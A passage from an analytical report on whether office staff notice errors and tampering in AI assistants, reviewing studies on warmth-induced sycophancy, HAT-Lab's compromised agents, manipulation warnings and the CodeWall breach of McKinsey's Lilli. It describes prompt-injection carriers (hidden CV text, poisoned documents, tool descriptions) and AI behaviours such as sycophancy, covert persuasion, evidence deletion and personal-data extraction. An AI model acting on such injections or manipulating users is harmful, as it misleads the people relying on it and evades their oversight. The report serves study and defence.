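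In a second experiment, 604 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time. People agreed with Theta about 75 per cent of the time after the machine video, 74 per cent after the tool video, 77 per cent after the companion video and 76 per cent with no video. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The machine video, which explained how a language model generates text, did help with one kind of error. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, for example by stating that divers could visit a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there. People agreed with about 62 per cent of these answers across all the groups, but with 57 per cent after the machine video. The tool video had no such effect, so calling an assistant a tool instead of a colleague may not make staff more alert.

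Even the machine video would do little to protect people from a false answer that contained no contradictions, because whether Theta's answers were correct had no reliable effect on how often people agreed with them.

### Training a model to be warm

In the experiments on readers, the researchers controlled the answers, but a firm that changes an assistant's personality may also change how often it is wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five language models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026).

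The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* describes an experiment that used 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, adding empathy, reassurance and a conversational tone while preserving every factual detail. They then trained language models on the rewritten replies and gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

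| Type of question | Increase in wrong answers after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

After adjusting for the model and the type of question, the average increase was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the researchers' own summary, uses the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. Most models reject the myth, but a warm model might begin its reply by calling coughing "an interesting response".

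The gap between the warm and original models was 7.43 points for questions with nothing added. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user's message included a false belief, such as a wrong guess at the answer. Agreeing with a user's false belief is called sycophancy.

Sycophancy could matter in a finance office even if nobody mentions their feelings. A manager who sees an odd price might ask the assistant, "£8,400 is normal for this supplier, isn't it?" A warm model would be more likely to confirm this false belief, and the manager could then sign off with more confidence than they had before asking.

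If a warm persona made an assistant give more wrong answers and made users accept a larger share of them, the two effects would multiply. Suppose a neutral assistant gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its user accepts 5 of them. If warmth raised the number of wrong answers to 17 and the share accepted to 67 per cent, the user would accept about 11. The two increases come from different tasks, so this example only shows how the effects would combine. No experiment has measured both together.

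### Whether warmth itself causes the errors

Training a model on new material can make it less accurate, regardless of the material's tone. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest warm model scored 8.6 points lower than its original on general knowledge. The researchers concluded that warmth probably caused the extra errors.

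Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They trained three models on conversations from the same public collection, but included a version with the original, unrewritten replies. Training on the original replies often lowered accuracy as much as warm training did. On questions about common misconceptions, a Llama model's accuracy fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either version. On trivia, a DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 49 to 35 per cent with the original replies, but only to 44 per cent with the warm ones. The Llama and Qwen models did slightly worse on trivia with the warm version.

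These results weaken the case against warmth but don't refute it. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, so the training itself had more opportunity to reduce accuracy. Their control also differs from the cold one, because GPT-4o wrote the cold replies and may have improved on the originals. A fair conclusion is that training on casual conversations can harm accuracy in any style, and a uniformly warm style sometimes adds to the harm. The phrase "can reduce accuracy" in the *Nature* title is easier to defend than "makes them less reliable" in the preprint's.

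Most firms that personify an assistant write the persona into the system prompt rather than retrain the model. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm system prompts could also reduce accuracy, but by less and not as consistently as retraining. With these prompts, accuracy fell most when users stated false beliefs, by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

Shi and colleagues also found mixed effects when they prompted models to be warm in every reply. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia fell from 73 to 62 per cent. A Llama model's score on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 22 per cent, but its score on mathematics rose from 39 to 65 per cent, perhaps because the longer instructions also encouraged it to reason. GPT-4o-mini scored highest on trivia when the prompt reserved warmth for emotional messages and asked for direct answers to factual ones. A firm could therefore keep a friendly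 assistant and still tell it to write invoice memos plainly, but the firm would have to test the result on its own model.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but *FIGS* (2026) found that eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were still often sycophantic under an ordinary system prompt. A prompt that told them to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made most of them more likely to withhold support when the user deserved it. The study shows that a few lines of instructions can change how readily a current model agrees with its user, though it did not compare personas.

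### How the experiments differ from office work

None of the people in these experiments had to answer for a mistake. In the warm-chatbot experiment, participants received 10p per question on top of their hourly pay and did not have to explain their answers later. A manager who approves a false invoice may have to explain it to an auditor. That prospect could make the manager check more carefully or feel more tempted to blame the assistant, as some managers seemed to do with ALEX-3. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

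The participants also lacked expertise, because the researchers chose questions that few people could answer from memory. Average familiarity with the topics was only about 2 on a seven-point scale. An accounts clerk, by contrast, knows what stationery usually costs. However, participants who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers, so feeling familiar with a subject doesn't guarantee that someone will spot an error.

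Repeated use could change the results in either direction. The warm-chatbot experiment took about 20 minutes, and the chatbot was wrong half the time, while a workplace assistant may be right for months. People do adjust when they see errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively, to use the tool for a chance at a 50-cent reward. But participants saw every failure, whereas office staff see only some, and if a persona produces trust resilience, staff could be slower to adjust even to the errors they see.

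None of the chatbots was a named colleague. The warm chatbot had no job title, and Alex had a name but no place in the user's team. The findings on warmth would apply to Heath Ledger only if the firm also gave it a chatty style. This evidence gives a firm more reason to remove compliments and emojis from an assistant's memos than to remove the assistant's name.

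## People working with compromised agents

The wrong answers in the experiments on warm chatbots were ordinary errors, not attempts to deceive. Li and colleagues studied something much closer to tampering. They had 303 people do realistic tasks with secretly compromised AI agents and asked whether anything had seemed odd. When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, participants reported something odd in 8.6 per cent of tasks and correctly described the attack in 2.7 per cent.

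The study did not vary how humanlike each agent was. The agents had labels such as HR-Agent and TripAgent, so a human name can't explain the low rates.

### The hiring task

Li and colleagues recruited participants online and built a platform, HAT-Lab, that imitates ordinary work with an AI assistant. Each person answered a survey, watched a short tutorial and did three of nine tasks, which took about 40 minutes in all.

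In the hiring task, the participant plays a manager choosing the best candidate for a job. They have a job description, a set of CVs and a chat window. The agent reads the CVs and recommends someone. One candidate's file contains text that is invisible on the page but readable by the software. This text makes the agent overstate the candidate's qualifications, including experience that is a priority in the job description.

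To the participant, the agent seems to be doing its job, because it names a candidate and gives reasons that match the job description. The participant would not see the hidden text by opening the CV, but could look for the experience the agent had praised and find it missing. A manager makes the same kind of check by opening the purchase order behind one of Heath Ledger's memos.

The other tasks varied in what the researchers altered and in how much a participant could see.

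| Task | What carried the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advert | One word in an odd spelling |
| Choose a job candidate | Hidden text in a CV | An overrated candidate |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a patient's questionnaire | A depression score that is far too high |
| Assess a programmer's code | A comment in the code | A flawed judgment of its quality |
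| Research a question | A web page | Invented citations |
| Suggest a software package | A false guide among the agent's stored documents | A malicious package with a plausible name |
| Book an appointment and a flight | Details kept from the first booking | Private health information in the flight booking |
| Answer emails | An email from the attacker | Personal data sent out and the evidence deleted |
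| Compare transport options | The description of a tool | A competitor's fare raised by $10 |

A careful reader could spot the odd spelling and recalculate the depression score from the patient's answers. The email agent deleted the evidence, so a participant who checked the inbox afterwards might have found nothing. In the booking task, the agent failed to keep two jobs apart, which is a fault rather than a deliberate change. An average across all nine tasks therefore combines attacks that left plenty of evidence with some that left very little.

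### What people noticed

Before the tasks, 75.9 per cent of participants said they often or always double-checked AI output. The detection rate was only 8.6 per cent, which suggests that much of their checking is superficial. One participant trusted the AI to get the logic right and looked only for simple syntax errors. Participants' accounts of their habits did not predict how well they would do. Those who reported frequent checking noticed attacks in 8.26 per cent of tasks, compared with 8.22 per cent for the rest.

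Li and colleagues describe the 8.6 per cent as a share of participants, but their figures fit only if it is a share of tasks. The results table lists 183 people who saw the static disclaimer, and no whole number of people out of 183 rounds to 8.6 per cent. Those people did 549 tasks in total, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6 per cent. Counting tasks also reproduces the percentages for the groups with stronger warnings.

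| Warning | People | Tasks | Tasks in which the person noticed something odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer shown once at the start | 183 | 549 | 47 (8.6%) |
| Reminder beside every response | 60 | 180 | 36 (20.0%) |
| Alert that interrupts the work | 60 | 180 | 45 (25.0%) |

The three counts add up to 128 out of 909 tasks, or 14.1 per cent, which matches the overall rate the researchers give. But they also say they randomly assigned people to balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99. Groups of those sizes can't produce rates of exactly 20.0 and 25.0 per cent, whether one counts people or tasks. If the real groups were 183, 60 and 60, the assignment was not balanced, and the people who got stronger warnings may have differed from the rest in other ways.

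Counting tasks also makes people look worse than they were. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, noticed an attack. Someone who works with a compromised agent for months gets many chances to notice. Suppose a manager has an 8.6 per cent chance of querying a supplier's inflated invoice each month, and each month is independent of the last. The chance of at least one query within a year is then:

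1 − 0.914¹² = 0.66, or about two in three

In practice the months are not independent, because a repeated price soon looks normal.

### "Unsure" answers and false alarms

Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable", and counted "unsure" as noticing. This is generous, because a person may be unsure about an output for reasons unrelated to the attack. The 2.7 per cent figure is stricter, since it includes only people who described how the attack worked. But a firm needs its staff to stop and ask about the candidate, even if they don't understand hidden text in a CV. The rate at which people would do that probably lies somewhere between the two figures.

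The timing of the question is also a problem, because it is unclear from the study's description whether participants filled in a questionnaire after each task or answered everything at the end. A later item in the sample questionnaire reveals that the material contained manipulated content. Participants who filled one in after each task therefore knew from the second task onwards that the agents might be compromised, which should have made attacks easier to spot. If they answered everything at the end, they had to remember what had seemed odd earlier.

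A more serious weakness is that every task involved a compromised agent. Without honest agents for comparison, nobody knows how often participants would have called normal work odd. That false-alarm rate is needed to calculate their sensitivity to the attacks.

Suppose people who saw only the disclaimer would have called an honest agent's work odd in 5 per cent of tasks, and people who got the alert would have done so in 17 per cent. Using the formula for sensitivity:

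Disclaimer: d′ = Z(0.086) − Z(0.05) = 0.28

Alert: d′ = Z(0.25) − Z(0.17) = 0.28

In this example, the alert triples the detection rate only by making people more likely to say that something is wrong, not by making them better at telling a compromised agent from an honest one. The false-alarm rates are invented, but nothing in the study rules them out.

A shopping experiment gives a rough idea of how often people suspect an assistant that steers them only slightly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one using a search engine or a chatbot. Some of the chatbots had hidden instructions to persuade people to buy sponsored books. Others described every book neutrally but listed the sponsored ones first.

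When the chatbot tried to persuade people, 22.3 per cent of them reported any bias. This fell to 14.6 per cent when the instructions also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. The published figures imply that about 10 per cent reported bias when the chatbot only changed the order. Compared with that group, roughly 5 more people in 100 reported bias under concealed persuasion, while 14 more in 100 chose a sponsored book.

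If HAT-Lab's participants were as ready as these shoppers to suspect an assistant that was doing almost nothing wrong, a detection rate of 8.6 per cent might mean that they could not spot the attacks at all. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different tasks and questions. The stricter measure suggests that at least a few people did understand what had happened.

### Absorbed in the task

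Li and colleagues think people missed the attacks mainly because the task took up all their attention. They call this task-focused tunnelling. One participant said they noticed no risk alerts because they were concentrating on solving problems. Only 24 per cent of people shown the opening disclaimer remembered noticing it.

This agrees with the 1993 flight simulation, but that experiment compared people who had other work with people who didn't. In HAT-Lab, everyone had a task to finish, and the researchers inferred what had absorbed people's attention largely from their comments. Other comments suggested different causes. One person checked the first few results and trusted the rest when those matched. Others thought that an agent this capable must also be safe, or became less careful as things went well.

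People may also pay attention and still run the wrong check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents whose work contained silent defects, faults that cause no visible failure. The defects did not come from tampering. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence hardly changed between tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

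The right fix depends on why managers approve false memos. If they are too busy, giving them fewer invoices should help. If they are making the wrong check, they could spend an hour adding up the figures in a false memo from Heath Ledger and still approve it, because the evidence is in the purchase order. HAT-Lab's results don't show which explanation is right, and both could be true.

Li and colleagues also report that people with low trust in the agent's output noticed attacks in 23 per cent of tasks, compared with 7 per cent for people with higher trust. They treat this as evidence that scepticism protects people. However, they measured trust after people had seen the output, and someone who has spotted something strange will trust it less.

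The 85 people who noticed an attack had trusted AI slightly less than the others before the experiment (3.68 versus 3.96 on a five-point scale). They were also more likely to have heard of or experienced problems with AI. But when the researchers compared tasks instead of people, initial trust made no difference to the detection rate.

### Technical professionals

Li and colleagues found that people in IT and other technical jobs noticed fewer attacks than other participants, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's work and assume the process behind it is sound. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and group sizes.

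| Warning | Technical professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%) | 33 of 342 tasks (9.6%) |
| Reminder | 16 of 87 tasks (18.4%) | 20 of 93 tasks (21.5%) |
| Alert | 14 of 63 tasks (22.2%) | 31 of 117 tasks (26.5%) |

The gaps are too small to establish a paradox. Under the disclaimer, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four. For all three groups combined, the figure is about one in five. Both estimates are too low because they treat each person's three tasks as independent.

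In the task of suggesting a software package, technical professionals noticed none of the attacks and other participants noticed 8.1 per cent. The percentages for the two coding tasks fit groups of about 22 professionals and 37 others, which would mean that no professionals and three others noticed an attack. If professionals had the same 8.1 per cent chance of noticing, a group of 22 would still miss every attack about one time in six. The researchers also intended the coding tasks for people with relevant experience, so some of the "general users" who did them may have been competent programmers.

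The evidence for a related claim about education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed attacks in 4.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 10.7 per cent for people with less education. If education made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.003. This test also treats each task as independent, and having a degree doesn't necessarily mean having expertise in the task.

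The results suggest that technical knowledge gave people no large advantage. A firm shouldn't assume that its IT staff would spot a compromised assistant just because they understand the technology. Whether an experienced accounts clerk would do better with invoices is unknown. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they defined expertise mainly by technical background, and that results might differ in finance, medicine and human resources.

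### Reminders and alerts

The reminder in HAT-Lab was a small icon and warning beside every response. The alert was a dialogue box that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing. Participants correctly described the attack in 17.2 per cent of tasks with the alert, compared with 2.7 per cent with the reminder. More false alarms can't easily explain the difference, because a vaguely suspicious person would still have to describe the right attack. However, an alert on the right output may have given them a hint.

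Li and colleagues rank the alert above the reminder, but the difference between 25 and 20 per cent could easily be chance. It is more surprising that participants reported nothing odd in three quarters of tasks even after the alert box had interrupted their work.

The alert worked far better in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Noticed something odd with the disclaimer | Noticed something odd with the alert |
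|---|---|---|
| Research a question | 9.8% | 50% |
| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answer emails | 9.3% | 15% |
| Compare transport options | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. A person can quickly check a letter's spelling or a citation, but reviewing emails or an itinerary takes longer. The explanation is reasonable, though each figure for the alert probably represents only about 20 people, so 15 per cent would be three people. For an assistant like Heath Ledger, the explanation implies that an alert would help more if the manager could see the original purchase order immediately, without searching for it.

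Warnings also had an unwelcome effect on people who missed the attack. Many of those who had seen reminders or alerts came away trusting AI more, and one participant said the alert had improved their sense of safety. In the alert group, people who missed the attack rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, compared with 3.96 for people who noticed it. Li and colleagues take the high ratings as a sign that users welcome a useful interruption, but the alert had failed to help the group that gave the higher ratings.

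### Flagging manipulation during a chat

A warning can also explain what the assistant is doing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface called DISARM that labels manipulative tactics, such as flattery or false urgency, during a chat. The 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim. For example, the chatbot might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. This is close to tampering with a system prompt, because the user can't see the instruction that shapes the advice.

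After the chatbot's third reply, people with DISARM saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve. The other participants talked to the same chatbot without the notice, tags or explanations.

Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. The chatbot was meant to raise the rating.

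| | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 250 | 238 |
| Average shift towards the chatbot's aim | 15.30 points | 3.30 points |
| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Increase in confidence in their own belief | 11.15 points | 10.73 points |

The flags reduced the shift by 78 per cent. The system had offered people topics that they had first rated low, and low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. This could explain part of the shift in both groups, but not the 12-point difference between them.

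People rarely challenged the chatbot's motives, even when they could see its tactics labelled. They carried on without resisting in 40.5 per cent of their messages and confronted the chatbot about its intentions in only 4.6 per cent. They objected to the content of its advice about six times as often as they confronted its intentions. An employee might similarly question the price on an invoice without wondering whether someone had altered the assistant.

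DISARM's flags came from the chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to write down its tactic and aim before each reply. A real firm would not have this advantage, because someone who tampers with an assistant such as Heath Ledger will not instruct it to disclose the tampering. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier hardly agreed with two human judges, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other.

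As in HAT-Lab, every participant had a dishonest assistant, so the experiment can't show whether DISARM would also make people reject good advice from an honest one. Wrongly flagging an accurate invoice memo could lead a manager to withhold a payment the firm owes.

### Resisting without noticing

People may also resist manipulation without reporting it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The researchers scripted 10 of the chatbot's 28 replies to be manipulative and kept the rest neutral. Participants could flag any reply they found manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the ten.

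Some participants also had a separate program that monitored the chat and appeared as a cartoon dog that barked at suspicious replies. People who could dismiss its warnings followed 53.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 per cent for people who had no warnings. Half the people without warnings chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than the alternative, compared with 13 per cent of those with dismissable warnings. But the warnings did not make people significantly more likely to flag a reply or to say afterwards that the chatbot had been manipulative.

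HAT-Lab's main measures record whether people noticed something odd, but not whether they hired the overrated candidate. A participant who didn't suspect the agent might still have picked someone else after reading the CVs, which would be a success for a firm. People can also notice a strange recommendation and accept it anyway.

When people had to write a reply to the warning before continuing, they followed 63.0 per cent of the recommendations. With only 30 people in each group, this rate was not clearly different from the rates with no warning or with a warning people could dismiss. Extra effort may still help in some tasks, but a firm can't assume that forcing staff to justify themselves will make them more careful.

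Unlike DISARM, the watching program had to judge the chatbot's replies from the outside. About four in thirteen of its warnings appeared on replies the researchers had scripted as neutral, so a warning system can evidently help without being perfect. But the study's main measures cover only the manipulative replies, so they do not show whether people also became more reluctant to follow good suggestions.

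A label may be much less effective than a well-timed warning. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told some participants in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books, and marked those books "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly below the 61.2 per cent who did so without any disclosure. People may regard a sponsored book as a good book, whereas few would knowingly pay more for a worse hotel.

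All these warnings apply to assistants that try to persuade. A tampered invoice memo can list a false price in the same style as the true ones, without flattering or rushing the manager, so a program that looks for manipulative language would find nothing to flag.

### Varying persona and tampering together

No experiment with language-model assistants appears to have varied persona and tampering independently. The closest is in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), where 502 people chatted with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed, in its system prompt, to collect personal information. Some of the malicious chatbots asked for it directly, some did something useful first, and others were empathetic, offering emotional support and stories about other people's experiences.

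All the malicious chatbots obtained more personal information than the ordinary one. The empathetic version collected less than the other two malicious versions, but people trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and found its questions no less relevant or justified. They trusted the direct version less than either of these. The malicious chatbots asked for personal information about equally often, so asking less does not explain why people trusted the empathetic version more than the direct one.

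This is the best available evidence that a humanlike manner can disguise a malicious instruction, but Zhan and colleagues did not include an empathetic chatbot with honest instructions. It is therefore unclear whether empathy raises trust in any chatbot by the same amount or has most of its effect when the instructions are malicious. The researchers also measured what participants disclosed and how they felt about the chat, but not whether they realised that someone had given the chatbot a hidden purpose. Empathy is only one part of a persona, and none of the chatbots had a job title or a place in a team.

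In some of the manipulative replies in the cartoon-dog experiment, the chatbot made humanlike claims, such as that it remembered the smell of bread. People flagged these more often than any other tactic, at 14 per cent, but still followed 73.3 per cent of the suggestions that came with them. The comparison is exploratory because each tactic went with a different decision, but it suggests that people can suspect a claim is false and still follow the advice.

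To test the question directly, researchers would need four groups of people, working with an assistant that is either named or unnamed and either honest or compromised. The honest versions would provide the false-alarm rate that HAT-Lab lacks. The study would also have to be large because people notice so little. If an unnamed agent's attacks attract attention in 8.6 per cent of tasks, detecting even a halving of that rate, with the usual 80 per cent chance of success, would take about 500 independent tasks for each version.

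A persona could reduce detection more when a warning has already raised it. If giving the assistant a name halved the 25 per cent detection rate that HAT-Lab's alert produced, about 150 tasks for each version would be enough to show the effect. The manager in such a study would have to decide whether to believe an alert about an invoice on one side of the screen or a familiar, confident memo from Heath Ledger on the other.

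## McKinsey's Lilli and its editable instructions

On 28 February 2026, a program run by the security firm CodeWall found a flaw in Lilli, McKinsey's in-house assistant, which tens of thousands of people use at work. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the flaw let an outsider read and change the database that held Lilli's system prompts, so CodeWall could have tampered with the assistant.

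CodeWall does not claim to have changed a prompt, and nobody has reported that altered instructions reached McKinsey's staff. The case therefore shows an opportunity for tampering, but it provides no direct evidence about whether consultants would have noticed or whether Lilli's human name would have made a difference.

### A named assistant with no job title

McKinsey gave Lilli to the whole firm in July 2023. It named the assistant after Lillian Dombrowski, the first professional woman it hired, in 1945. She later became the firm's controller and corporate secretary. McKinsey's *Meet Lilli, our generative AI tool* says the firm chose the name because the software is as "nimble, flexible, and thorough as she was". One associate partner calls Lilli "a thought-sparring partner".

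Lilli is mildly personified. McKinsey publicly describes it as a platform or a tool, without mentioning a job title or a place on the organisational chart.

When a consultant asks a question, Lilli searches McKinsey's documents, picks out five to seven relevant items and summarises them with links. It can also suggest experts to contact. The law firm Foley noted that a "Sources" section under each response gives page numbers.

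About a year after the launch, McKinsey reported that 72 per cent of its staff were active on Lilli and entered more than 500,000 prompts a month. In a firm of 40,000 people, that is about 17 prompts a month for each active user.

### What CodeWall reported

CodeWall sells automated security testing. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that he asked an AI model to find well-known organisations that publish rules for outside security testers. The model suggested McKinsey. CodeWall's program then found that parts of Lilli's web interface accepted requests without a login, and one of those parts passed requests to the database unsafely. CodeWall says the program had full access within two hours.

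CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. CodeWall says that McKinsey's head of security replied the next day and that the firm closed the unprotected entry points. CodeWall published its report on 9 March. McKinsey said it had fixed the problem within hours, and that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised outsider had accessed confidential client information.

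McKinsey's statement covers client data but omits the part of the report most relevant to tampering. It does not address whether an outsider could have edited the prompts or whether anyone had.

CodeWall said the database held 46.5 million chat messages, records of 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, and 95 sets of prompts and model settings. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, found the flaw credible but the figures poorly supported. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and it did not distinguish the data its program could have reached from the data it retrieved. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm stored the files themselves separately and that they were "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*).

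D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, reached a similar view in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. He thinks the public record supports the general account of the break-in but doesn't independently prove every figure or step.

The main evidence that an outsider could change the prompts is also CodeWall's own account. Price told The Stack that McKinsey staff had proofread and amended the report before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey could have objected to this claim, although agreeing to a text does not mean confirming everything in it.

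It is also unclear whether McKinsey's rules for outside testers covered Lilli. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) describes the test as part of McKinsey's disclosure programme, but Kiledjian found no confirmation that the programme included the live system.

### What a consultant would have seen

CodeWall listed several things an attacker could have done by rewriting Lilli's prompts, the first of which was to skew its advice. Suppose a consultant asks how quickly a certain kind of factory investment pays for itself, and McKinsey's archive has six relevant projects, where the investment paid for itself in 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 and 8 years, an average of 4.5. If an attacker has altered the prompt to make Lilli favour the quickest, it cites only the first three and gives an average of 2.7 years.

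The answer would look normal, and every link would lead to a real project with the right figure. To find the missing projects, the consultant would have to search the archive without Lilli or ask someone who knows the field. An expert Lilli suggested might be a poor choice, because the altered prompt could affect those suggestions too.

A consultant who opened the sources would discover a cruder change, such as a figure that doesn't appear in the cited document. But CodeWall also reported that the database held 3.68 million excerpts from the documents Lilli draws on. If someone altered an excerpt, Lilli could summarise it correctly and still give a false answer. The consultant would then need to open the original file, which should still be accurate if McKinsey stored it separately.

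CodeWall also warned that an attacker could make Lilli put confidential information into its answers, which consultants might then copy into emails or documents for clients. A consultant writing a proposal for a retailer might see a competitor's profit margin in one of Lilli's answers. It would look like a useful benchmark, and checking its accuracy wouldn't help because the figure could be correct.

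The consultant would instead have to find out where the figure came from and whether the client was allowed to see it. Someone who had worked for the competitor might recognise it at once. McKinsey says its staff remove confidential client details from the documents they curate for its archive, which should reduce this risk. However, consultants also enter confidential client data into Lilli, the only AI platform where the firm lets them do so, according to Entrepreneur's *McKinsey Is Using AI to Create PowerPoints*.

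An attacker could also have removed Lilli's safeguards, such as instructions to withhold internal data or to ignore commands hidden in documents. Most consultants would probably have seen no change, because ordinary requests rarely lead to a refusal. Someone who asked for a document Lilli had refused to share might have received it and assumed the software had improved.

Users could spot the change by comparing Lilli's new response with its earlier refusal, but few keep a record of refusals. The damage would also depend on whether separate software checks each person's permissions before Lilli can retrieve a document. If it does, deleting an instruction from the prompt won't give unauthorized users access to the document.

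### Whether a changed prompt leaves a trace

CodeWall wrote that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", unlike a compromised server. Kiledjian considers this too absolute. A database can keep an audit log, which records each change, when it happened and which account made it. A firm can also save every version of a prompt and set up alerts for unusual edits. Any of these would provide evidence of a changed prompt.

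That evidence might not identify the attacker. Choda (2026), in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, explains that the flaw gave an outsider the same database privileges as Lilli's own software. An audit log might therefore attribute the change to Lilli's software. Investigators would have to match the log entry with records of incoming web requests to find out where the change came from.

The public accounts don't show what records McKinsey kept. The forensic investigators presumably had some, but "no evidence" could mean that complete records showed nothing wrong or that the records were incomplete. Kiledjian also questioned whether the nine days between discovery and publication were enough to establish that nobody else had used the flaw earlier. According to Price, McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed it for more than two years.

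Records also do little good if nobody checks them. CodeWall's program caused a series of database errors while finding a way in, but no published account mentions McKinsey noticing the intrusion before CodeWall's email.

CodeWall further claimed that when a prompt changes, "nobody notices until the damage is done". The low detection rates in HAT-Lab make this plausible for any one user, but Lilli has tens of thousands. Suppose an attacker altered 1 per cent of its 500,000 answers a month, and consultants complained about one in 100 of the altered answers and one in 1,000 of the rest. McKinsey would receive:

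Complaints about altered answers: 5,000 × 0.01 = 50

Complaints about other answers: 495,000 × 0.001 = 495

Many people would have noticed something wrong in this example, which uses invented rates. But whoever handled the complaints would have to recognise that about one in 11 had a different cause from the others. Language models make enough ordinary mistakes that each complaint, read on its own, might not seem worth investigating.

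### Whether staff trust a tool because it is their own

CodeWall also predicted that consultants would trust the altered output "because it came from their own internal tool". This prediction is about the employer's endorsement, which could affect how people treat an assistant with or without a human name.

The most relevant research is a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). It defines these advisers as AI systems that people reasonably believe provide information on an organisation's behalf, including tools that employers give their staff. The review covers 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as searching for products, answering questions and making medical decisions. The studies mostly concerned ordinary errors, and none tested whether staff noticed tampering with an employer's assistant.

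Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) from verification and reliance. By their classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. A study that records only the final decision can't show whether someone accepted a wrong answer because they never doubted it or because they checked it and missed the error.

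They found no study that could establish whether people scrutinise an organisation's AI adviser less closely than other sources, such as an ordinary search engine. They also describe the effect of an organisation's branding as understudied. CodeWall's prediction is therefore plausible but untested.

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues argue that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted invites people to treat its answers as checked, so an employer's own promotion might weaken scepticism. In a public case study, McKinsey wrote that its staff can use Lilli "confident that all interactions and data are secure". The statement is about confidentiality, but an employee could easily take it as an assurance of accuracy too.

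Lilli's source links could counteract this. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies in which people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, but explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete.

But links can also reassure people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations. Those who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less, perhaps because they were more sceptical to begin with.

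### An in-house tool at another company

*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant much like Lilli at a technology company with more than 300,000 employees. The assistant searched the company's human resources documents and sometimes wrote an answer with links to its sources. The researchers examined search records, surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten. They did not study tampering or compare humanlike and plain versions of the assistant.

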